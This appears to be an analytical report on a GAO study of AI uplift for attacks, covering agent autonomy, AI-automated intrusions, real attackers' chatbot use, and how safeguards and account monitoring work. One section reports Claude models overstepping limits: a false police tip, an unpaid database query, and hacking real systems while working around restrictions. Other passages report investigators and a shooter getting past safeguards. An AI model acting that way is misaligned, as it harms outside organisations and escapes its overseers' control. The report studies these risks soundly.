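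The time AI saves on research and synthesis has probably grown since the trials, because the models have improved. Hong and colleagues tested AI from 2025, as did Zhang and colleagues. GAO tested the platforms of spring 2026, and the products on sale now are stronger still.

GAO could measure how much time AI saves in its own scenarios. It already has the experts and a standard for what counts as viable. It would also need a second group of similarly skilled investigators, using a search engine and no AI, and a record of how long they took to reach the same standard. Comparing several pairs of groups, with and without AI, would be better than comparing one, because some people work faster than others.

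## Why would more autonomous AI agents increase the risk?

An AI agent can carry out parts of a plan that a chatbot would leave to its user. Someone who asks a chatbot how to put on a charity concert gets a list of jobs, such as finding a hall and selling tickets. An agent would split the goal into steps and start on them. It would search for halls, email several, read the replies, and write to others if the first ones were full. It could also build a ticket page and check that the payment button worked, but the organiser would still have to do physical jobs such as putting out the chairs.

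A chatbot and an agent can run on the same language model, but the agent has additional software that turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending a message. The software then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit or ends the attempt.

If a chatbot's instructions fail, the user has to notice, work out why, and come back with another question. An agent gets the error message directly and can try something else within seconds, repeatedly, without the user present. So an agent needs less of the user's time and, where it works well, less of the user's skill.

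In a *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on malicious uses of generative AI, GAO wrote that pairing generative AI with systems that make and adjust plans autonomously could allow the combined system to complete "complex and open-ended malicious instructions". Its example was modest. It described AI that both writes and sends phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. But "open-ended" instructions could cover more than that. In the covert tests, the investigators had to decide what to ask next at every turn. Someone with a capable agent could state the aim and leave many of those questions to the software.

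### Which work an agent could take over

Agents would change research the least, because chatbots already do much of it. An agent can also check sources against each other before answering. Such a check might have caught the misplaced roads on one platform's map in GAO's tests, but the investigators found the high walls by visiting the site.

Agents can also correspond with many people for weeks, although some of those people will ask awkward questions or want to meet. They can fill in forms and make bookings until a website asks for proof of identity. They are strongest at writing software because they can immediately test whether a program runs. A person still has to do any task that involves handling objects or being in a particular place.

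The invented 70-day project from the discussion of planning time had 14 days of planning and 56 days of everything else. If 16 of those 56 days were online work and an agent cut them to one, the project would take 15 fewer days.

| Work | Without AI | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 14 days | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Online work | 16 days | 16 days | 1 day |
| Physical work | 40 days | 40 days | 40 days |
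| Total | 70 days | 56.5 days | 41.5 days |
| Speed-up | – | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

The agent saves 15 days on top of the 13.5 that the chatbot saved. But even a perfect agent could not make the project more than 1.75 times as fast, because the 40 days of physical work remain. If the chance of discovery is again 1% a day, the overall chance falls from 43% with a chatbot to 34% with an agent. The agent's advantage depends on the 16 days of online work, so an attack that involves hardly any would gain little more from an agent than from a chatbot.

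A wholly digital attack involves almost no physical work. Suppose a hacking project also takes 70 days, and a person spends one of them making decisions. If an agent does the other 69 days' work in one day, the project takes two days, which is 35 times faster.

Agents also let an attacker attempt many digital attacks at once, since running another copy of an agent costs little more than the computing time. An attacker who has to be physically present can only be in one place at a time. Autonomy can therefore increase the number of hacking attempts as well as the speed of each, and the number may matter more. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred tries, someone who makes a thousand tries should expect about ten successes.

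### What agents have done in cyberattacks

GAO released its technology assessment of AI and cybersecurity on 20 November 2026, two days after the covert tests. The assessment lists three officials as contacts, including Walsh. GAO wrote that AI is increasing the speed and scale of malicious activity online and gave two examples from 2026, both from industry reports, not its own investigations.

In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial generative AI services in a widespread attack and compromised several devices. The attacker already held stolen passwords, and the devices lacked basic protections. In the June case, where attackers used agents to test malicious code, the agents also searched published security research for new techniques and reported the results.

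Neither example quite shows the trend towards autonomous attacks that GAO describes. GAO's account of the February case does not show how much the AI did without direction, so the case is better evidence that AI helps unskilled people. The agents in the June case worked through several stages, but only in test environments.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has described cases that fit the trend better. On 13 November, it issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. According to the alert (reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning*, 2026), a user sets a goal in ordinary language and AI agents do most of the remaining work. The developer intended the tool for authorised tests, but attackers had been using it since at least August.

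The FBI said that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, the kind administrators have, in under three hours. Attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people in one set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Another set, on customers of the ConnectWise backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations or accounts. The FBI also said that the tool lets people with minimal expertise attack several targets at once.

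Amazon, which develops AI models and sells cloud services, published its own threat report on the same day. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who wrote that such tools had moved from experiments to "sustained, multi-objective offensive operations that run with minimal human intervention". In one campaign, attackers stole access to AI services and used it for further thefts, so the victims were paying for the AI. Greig also reports that Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state. ARTEX's users therefore include well-resourced groups as well as beginners, and the groups' successes are weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve.

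On 5 December, the FBI issued a wider warning about AI-assisted attacks on government, law enforcement and private companies, but gave no count of incidents. Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps defend their networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. But people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the warning, *FBI* (2026).

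This is good evidence that agents now do much of the work in some real intrusions, but weaker evidence about how much harm they add. The "under three hours" figure applies to some of the intrusions, presumably among the fastest, and the FBI did not say how long a skilled human team would have taken. Some of the victims might have been hacked even without agents.

The tool's spread is also hard to interpret, because an unknown number of its users are researchers and authorised testers. ThreatRoundup reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, so the withdrawal didn't stop people from using it.

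Not every computer failure that month should be attributed to AI agents. An FBI official said ARTEX did not appear to be connected to the outages then affecting US banks, airports and email, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

### How long a task agents can finish alone

METR measures an agent's autonomy by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

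To estimate it, METR gives each model more than a hundred software tasks and compares its results with the times that people took. Each model attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR then fits a curve (a logistic regression) that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, *t*. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

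A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, where log *t* = *a*/*b*. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would fail at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it might finish such a task in 20 minutes. The horizon is therefore not the length of time an agent can run unattended.

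At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and its successor, Opus 4.6, soon reached about 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that much too conservative. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR found in its November update that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours. Horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the three doublings from five hours to 40 take about 11 months.

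The individual figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks, the human times for many of those were guesses, and the best models were close to completing the whole set. METR has since added longer tasks, so the November figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The upward trend is much more certain than the figure for any one model.

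Agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

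This weakness matters more to Walsh's warning than the exact number of hours. An agent trying to break into a computer quickly finds out whether it has succeeded, but the only way to fully test a plan for a physical attack is to carry it out. METR's trend is therefore fairly good evidence about the future of hacking and poor evidence about bombings, although physical plots also include some online work that an agent could check.

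Time horizons also leave out the person in charge, who is still present in the attacks the FBI described. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that tested people working with AI. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make an AI training program run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain from changing only the model, but it comes from one task with immediate feedback, and results from legitimate research may not carry over to crime.

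### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

In the attacks above, agents helped a person who wanted to do harm, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic described such cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by federal, state and local government agencies. The models had submitted forms they should not have, run commands on other organisations' servers, and accessed data that was restricted or required a fee.

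In the best-known case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming it might have information. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police.

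It is debatable whether the model broke its instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. A sensible employee would have understood that the police don't want invented evidence. The case shows how hard it is to list every forbidden action in advance.

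In a clearer case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a statistics project when it queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls most such behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The descriptions are compatible because Anthropic was referring to consequences and the White House to permission. Anthropic responded to the problem by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

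Anthropic had also reported more serious incidents earlier in the year. In four of these, Claude models broke into real systems while following instructions for hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

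We can learn little from the rate of four cases in 481 million about how agents behave when they have the opportunity. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further, and many of those did not involve hacking. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately turned on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had been set up to hack, so ordinary users should not expect a rate anything like this.

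None of these incidents is an example of what Walsh warned about, because no malicious user was involved. They are still relevant because they show that agents can get past some restrictions on real websites without anyone telling them how, and an attacker could benefit from the same persistence. That persistence might also make agents risky for criminals to use, since an agent might send the police a message that nobody requested.

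### Errors, records and checks

Agents' mistakes accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). This is a good reason to doubt that somebody could leave a whole plot to an agent without supervising it.

But an agent can correct mistakes. Suppose each try at a step fails 5% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and gets one retry. If the two tries are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time (0.05²), so the agent completes all 20 steps about 95% of the time. The objection therefore depends on whether the agent can recognise a failure and recover from it. A failed attempt to enter a computer system usually has minor consequences. A mistake with explosives can injure or kill the person making it, so retries help much less.

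By the same arithmetic, a longer task can give AI companies, banks and websites more chances to stop the attacker. An agent that has to pass 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of stopping it, would be stopped 64% of the time. But real checks are not independent. A filter that misses one step may miss the next for the same reason, especially when each step looks like ordinary work.

Agents also leave records, and a company that keeps them can help the police reconstruct what a user did. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. But a record prevents an attack only if someone reads it in time. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, even though this happened in the company's own test. According to the FBI, ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which may set off alarms, but an attack can be over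 before the defenders have organised a response. An AI company also has no record of what people do with a model that they run on their own computers.

Records are probably a bigger obstacle to physical attacks, because these take weeks of physical work, which leaves time to act on the records. But records may be less of a deterrent to a person who expects to die in the attack than to a thief who wants to keep stealing.

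Defenders can use agents too. They can examine their own source code before an attacker sees it, and fix a flaw once to protect every customer. But GAO found that defenders struggle with cost, a shortage of skills and poor data sharing, and that AI systems give attackers new things to attack. Caution also slows defenders down. One of GAO's 16 policy options is to require a person to authorise consequential actions by AI. That makes sense for a hospital, where a mistaken shutdown could hurt patients, but attackers can ignore such rules.

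It is still unclear whether agents help attackers or defenders more. GAO's experts said there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do for either side. The balance probably varies by target. Agents may help a large bank more than they help its attackers, but that may not be true for a small town that can't afford to install updates.

### From hacking to physical attacks

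GAO tested only chatbots, so the claim that agents increase the risk of physical attacks is an inference, but its basic reasoning is sound. If some would-be attackers fail because the online work is too long or too hard, and an agent can do that work, more of them will reach the physical stage.

How much agents would increase the risk depends on where would-be attackers fail now. If nearly all of them give up or get caught during the physical work, removing the online work would change little. If many lose interest during weeks of tedious preparation at a computer, agents could matter a good deal, even though the possible speed-up in the example above is only 1.75 times. The cyberattacks can't show which is true, because hackers don't face the physical stage.

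An agent might also replace some of the people a plotter would otherwise need. Someone who can't write software once had to find a programmer, who might refuse or tell the police. A capable agent removes the need for that programmer, but it can't replace a helper who has to go somewhere or carry something in person.

Hacking can also cause physical harm, so digital and physical attacks are less distinct than the 70-day example suggests. Both of GAO's grid plans needed a person on the ground. Disrupting a power company through its computers would take far less physical work, and the FBI lists energy among the sectors that attackers have targeted with ARTEX. However, the FBI describes stolen data and attempted sign-ins, not blackouts. Turning access to a company's network into a loss of power may require knowledge of its equipment that an agent doesn't have. But if agents do raise the risk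 to the grid, they will probably do so through hacking before they make much difference to attacks with drones or guns.

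## Have real attackers used AI in this way?

Several people who carried out attacks in 2025 and 2026 had asked a chatbot for practical help beforehand, and at least some got it. It is much harder to establish whether the help affected the attacks. In the best-documented case, the suspect already had a gun, and he could have found the answers to his questions elsewhere.

ABC News's story on the GAO report mentioned shootings in Florida and Canada and a failed attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles. The evidence about these cases varies widely in quality. Chat logs from a prosecutor's files are strong evidence of what a chatbot told someone, while a lawsuit or an unsourced magazine article offers only allegations. The subject of the conversation also matters, because someone can discuss violent fantasies with a chatbot for months without learning anything useful for an attack, although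 the conversation may still encourage them.

### Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors hold the suspect's ChatGPT messages as evidence, and several news organisations have obtained them. On the day of the shooting, he asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when the student union was busiest, according to The New York Times' *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*. He was in jail awaiting trial when the article was published.

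About three minutes before the first shots, he asked ChatGPT how to make a shotgun ready to fire. It explained, and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different model. The television station WCTV found this exchange by comparing the chat logs with the police timeline, according to the US magazine Mother Jones (2026). Other messages were about his unhappiness. When he wrote about a failed attempt to date a girl, the chatbot tried to console him, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

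This was a small amount of practical help. Gun owners ask how their guns work, and students ask when a building is busy. The chat history looks alarming only as a whole, because it also contained suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court. A safeguard that checks one message at a time would probably miss the pattern.

The published messages do not show whether any safeguard was triggered. In April 2026, a year after the shooting, WLRN (2026) reported that it was still not publicly known whether OpenAI had flagged the account beforehand. OpenAI says it identified the account after the attack and gave the information to the police. "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime," a spokesperson told reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

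OpenAI has since argued in court that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Whatever its legal merits, the argument is relevant to uplift because other sources could have supplied the same facts. The attack would probably have happened without ChatGPT. But if the suspect really did not know how to operate the gun, finding out another way might have delayed him by a few minutes, which can matter in a shooting.

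### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence. The company later confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered telling the police but decided against it. According to Mother Jones, company leaders thought the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

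The shooter evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named the shooter, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company's safeguards had detected a dangerous user eight months before the attack, but the detection achieved very little. No one has shown that the safeguards detected the user in the Florida case.

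ChatGPT's contribution is far less certain. As of April, nobody had made the June 2025 conversations public. In September, Mother Jones published an account of alleged conversations in which the chatbot vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the article did not describe its sources. A further allegation followed in November, that ChatGPT had given advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) attributes this allegation to another media report.

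If the November allegation is true, the shooter received practical help, but the conduct OpenAI has confirmed is mostly talk about violence. ABC News wrote that gunmen had used AI to plan both shootings, "according to authorities", but the public evidence is much stronger for the Florida shooting than for the Canadian one.

There were many other warning signs. Mother Jones reports that the shooter had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalisation and immersion in violent material online, and that police had taken guns from the home and later returned them. (The shooter used different guns in the attack.) Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* also suggests that the shooter did not need a chatbot to become interested in weapons. The attack could easily have happened without AI, though nobody can rule out that months of conversation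 with a chatbot made it more likely.

### Weapons engineering in Yemen and Russia

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group of engineers in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 km. Anthropic found no attack in this case. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code.

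Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours its members returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

ABC News said the users had "unsuccessfully attempted" to build missiles with the model. That is fair about the missiles, but it makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were, since Claude had done a good deal of engineering before the test failed.

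The group would probably have continued without Claude. Anthropic says that in its weapons-development cases, the users already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware. Claude may have saved them from finding programmers, or let a small team attempt more at once. Anthropic could see only part of the programme, and it does not estimate how long the same software would have taken without AI.

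The company describes five other weapons cases, three in China and two in Russia. In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. The team started in mid-May 2026 and got as far as loading code onto real circuit boards. These groups were closer to arms developers than to the lone attackers in GAO's scenarios, so their cases are weak evidence about what a novice could do.

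The weapons cases may be better evidence of a trend in what the models can do. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving a drone or a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

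### Bombings, a stabbing and an armed group

The attack most similar to GAO's bomb scenarios took place in Las Vegas in January 2025, when a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel. Mother Jones reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said that ChatGPT warned him against harmful or illegal activities but still gave him publicly available information. If that information was easy to find, he could probably have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

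Federal authorities made a similar claim about the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. They said records from an AI chat application showed that the bomber had researched explosives. But prosecutors also charged another man with supplying him with materials, which makes it harder to credit AI with a decisive part, since a chatbot cannot provide physical materials.

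The same month, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Finland. Court documents describe hundreds of queries to ChatGPT over nearly four months, including research on tactics, hiding evidence and earlier mass killings, according to a CNN report that Mother Jones cites. That is much more use than the published Florida messages show. A stabbing needs little technical knowledge, so the boy could have done it without the research. Court documents are unlikely to show how the conversations affected his resolve.

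Chatbots can also contribute to violence without giving technical help. A lawsuit over the death of a Florida man alleges that Google's Gemini drew him into delusional missions, and that on one of them he went armed to the area around Miami International Airport and came close to a mass-casualty attack. If this is true, the chatbot helped create the intention to do harm, whereas GAO tested the danger from a user who already has a plan. No court has yet accepted the allegation. Google said that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect.

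Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) notes in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) that the details remain undisclosed, so nobody outside the investigation can judge what the AI contributed.

The fullest account of an organised group using AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to Ingram, who writes a newsletter, her study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The former members described using chatbots to improve explosives and tactics, and some said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich found that actual use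 of AI had remained conventional.

One episode shows how much practical work can remain after a plan is made. ISWAP used AI to learn how fighters could jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the jump, The Decoder reports. By Ingram's account, the fighters then captured their target base. The AI's advice may therefore have been useful to a commander willing to lose that many men in training, but few lone attackers could make progress that way. All of this evidence rests on the memories of former members of the groups, who may overstate or understate what AI did.

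### How many cases there are

Two research organisations have published unofficial counts of such cases. ICCT identified at least 11 terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and late October 2026, or about one every two months, though its analysis covers 12 violent plots. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases of AI being used as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

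A total of deaths "linked to" AI can include deaths that AI did not cause. If someone kills ten people after asking a chatbot one trivial question, all ten can be counted. The two counts also differ in scope, so the larger number is not a sign of growth.

Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in threat assessment in the United States and Canada, and several said that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing. One had seen half a dozen recently, most of them involving possible violence at work. Their experience and access to confidential files make their impressions worth considering, but outsiders can't check the files, and six cases are too few to establish a trend.

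Even a reliable rise in the number of plots involving AI would be hard to interpret, because AI use in general is rising. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 plots a year and plotters use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else. If that rate goes from 10% to 30%, the number of plots involving AI rises from 10 to 30, even if AI never makes any difference to an attack. To show that AI adds to the danger, researchers would need to find that the total number of plots had gone up, or that plotters with AI got further than similar plotters without it.

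### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Most cases become public because the police seize a phone or computer, usually after an arrest or an attack. Plotters who are never caught don't appear in court records, so the known plots probably include too many careless people and may make AI look less useful than it is to careful ones. Court records also miss people who give up after a chatbot refuses to help, so they leave out some of the safeguards' successes as well as some of their failures.

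An AI company can see conversations that the police can't, but it can't see what its users ask a rival's product. Business accounts are another gap, because companies that sell them often promise to examine customers' conversations only in exceptional circumstances. A source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that these accounts are often "a total blind spot". This is a problem if many of the threats concern workplaces.

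The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Readers who treated them as representative would overestimate how sophisticated most misusers are.

News coverage tends to make AI's role in attacks look larger than it was. A single question to a chatbot can become the headline, even though an attacker's use of a search engine is no longer news. Reporters now ask about AI after an attack, and investigators know to look for it, so some of the apparent increase since early 2025 may come from better detection. Coverage also tends to focus on the AI's answers and leave out what the attacker learned from videos, books or friends, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot was the main source or one of many.

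### Speed and autonomy in the known cases

None of these cases shows that AI shortened the preparation for an attack. In Finland the boy used ChatGPT for nearly four months, and in Tumbler Ridge eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. These intervals don't refute the claim about speed either, since the attackers might have taken longer without AI, or had no wish to hurry. In Florida, ChatGPT answered the question about the gun within minutes of the attack, but that doesn't show that the planning was short.

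The best support for faster planning comes from the threat assessors. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now make a plan "in just a few minutes" that they could not have put together themselves. Another assessor said that technical answers gave insecure people a feeling of power. If he is right, chatbots may speed up the decision to attack as well as the research, and tests with professional investigators could never detect a faster decision. But the assessors were describing their own cases, without a comparison group of similar people who had no chatbot.

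Court records often contain the dates of a suspect's first searches, purchases and visits. Researchers could use these dates to compare how long plotters took to prepare similar attacks with and without AI. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways, but it would bear directly on Walsh's claim.

In the published accounts of the shootings, the stabbing and the bombings, people asked a chatbot questions and then acted themselves. None of these accounts describes an agent carrying out part of the preparation. In the Yemeni and Russian weapons projects, agents did part of the work, writing and testing software, while people set the goals and handled the hardware. The Yemeni project ran into trouble at the physical test.

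That the other attackers did not use agents is weak evidence about whether future attackers will. The attacks in Las Vegas, Florida, Palm Springs and Finland all took place in the first half of 2025, when agents could complete only much shorter tasks than they can now. If attackers have begun to use agents since then, the public record would probably not show it yet, because chat logs from an attack in late 2026 may not come out in court until 2027 or later.

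## What can the companies and the government do about it?

AI companies use several safeguards at once, so that one may stop a request that gets past another. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter prompts and responses, suspend suspicious accounts and occasionally contact the police. GAO's investigators got past these safeguards on all four platforms. The companies say they have since improved the safeguards. The government can test whether they have, and Congress could require safeguards or outside tests.

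### How the safeguards work

Developers train a model on examples of requests it should refuse. With enough examples, it also refuses similar requests. This works best when people ask openly for something dangerous, and less well when a request is unlike those the model was trained to refuse. In 2024, GAO reported that, according to experts, attackers don't need advanced programming knowledge because they may only have to write the right text. Developers can make a model refuse more readily, but then it also refuses a nurse who asks which doses of a drug are lethal.

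Refusals slowed GAO's investigators but did not stop them. Brinsa reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentary on the full GAO report, that the investigators' first prompts, prepared from published research, failed on all four platforms. They got their plans only because they kept trying.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks the user's request, the answer or both. It can block an answer even when the main model doesn't refuse the request. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described fast filters that block material in real time and more powerful ones that look for attempted jailbreaks afterwards. The fast filters have to run before the user sees the answer, which limits how much they can examine. The later checks can be more thorough, but the user may already have the information by then. Filters also detect only what they were trained to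 detect, so one built to recognise work on dangerous viruses could easily miss a plan to shoot at a substation.

Account monitoring covers more than one message or conversation, so it has the best chance of catching a pattern like the one in the Florida chat logs, where most of the questions looked ordinary individually, but it is often slow. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's covert account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. A late suspension can help because someone with a finished plan still has to carry it out, but only if the company also tells somebody who can intervene.

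Suspending accounts quickly could do more good than making the filter much better. If a filter misses a fraction *m* of harmful answers and a user makes *n* independent attempts before losing the account, the chance that at least one harmful answer gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The numbers below are invented, except for 300, which is roughly the number of prompts GAO discussed with one company.

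| Harmful answers the filter misses | Attempts before suspension | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

In this example, cutting the user off after ten attempts helps more than making the filter ten times as accurate. The formula doesn't account for attackers learning from refusals, which raises their chances, or for the fact that a single harmful answer is rarely a complete plan, which lowers them. Attackers can also open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. With ten accounts and ten attempts on each, the chance in the third row rises from 10% to 63%. So suspension works well only if the company can recognise the same person coming back.

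Police can do things that no AI company can, such as visiting someone at home, but it is hard for companies to decide whom to report. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its monitoring catches 90% of the plotters but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. Staff can review the flagged accounts before calling anyone, but they have to judge from text whether a person means it. Companies therefore set a high threshold for reports, which can miss real attackers, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. With a low threshold, police would visit the homes of many novelists and unhappy teenagers, some of whom might then stop telling anyone what they were thinking.

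All of these safeguards are weaker because a company can't see why someone is asking, which was also Walsh's point about motive. Checking who the user is would partly solve this. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its filters don't restrict. If a company can verify that someone does legitimate research, it can be stricter with everyone else without hindering that research. But the public would lose some useful answers, and the researchers would lose some privacy.

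None of this has to work perfectly to be useful. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the aim to preventing burglary. Breaking a window is easy, but a burglar who does it repeatedly has to deal with alarms, cameras and the police. Burglars, though, want to avoid prison and steal again, so the comparison is less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one usable plan and doesn't expect to survive.

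### Did the safeguards fail?

The company that sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts into thirds seems to think its safeguards mostly worked. Walsh replied that the investigators still got what they wanted.

OpenAI made a similar argument with more exact numbers. In its letter to GAO, the company said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is less than 1%. (This may be the same company that FedScoop described without naming, since the totals are close.)

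OpenAI's count and GAO's finding can both be right, but the remedy depends on which answers supplied the plan. If the three bad answers contained its essential parts, OpenAI has a small number of serious failures and needs better filters. If the investigators assembled much of the plan from answers that OpenAI's policy allows, enforcing the policy better would not help, and the company would have to judge whole conversations or change what it permits. The transcripts would probably show which of these happened. GAO was right not to publish them, but it could let federal testers with the right clearance read them in confidence.

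GAO printed a response from each company. According to the report's table of contents, Anthropic's takes up six pages, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one.

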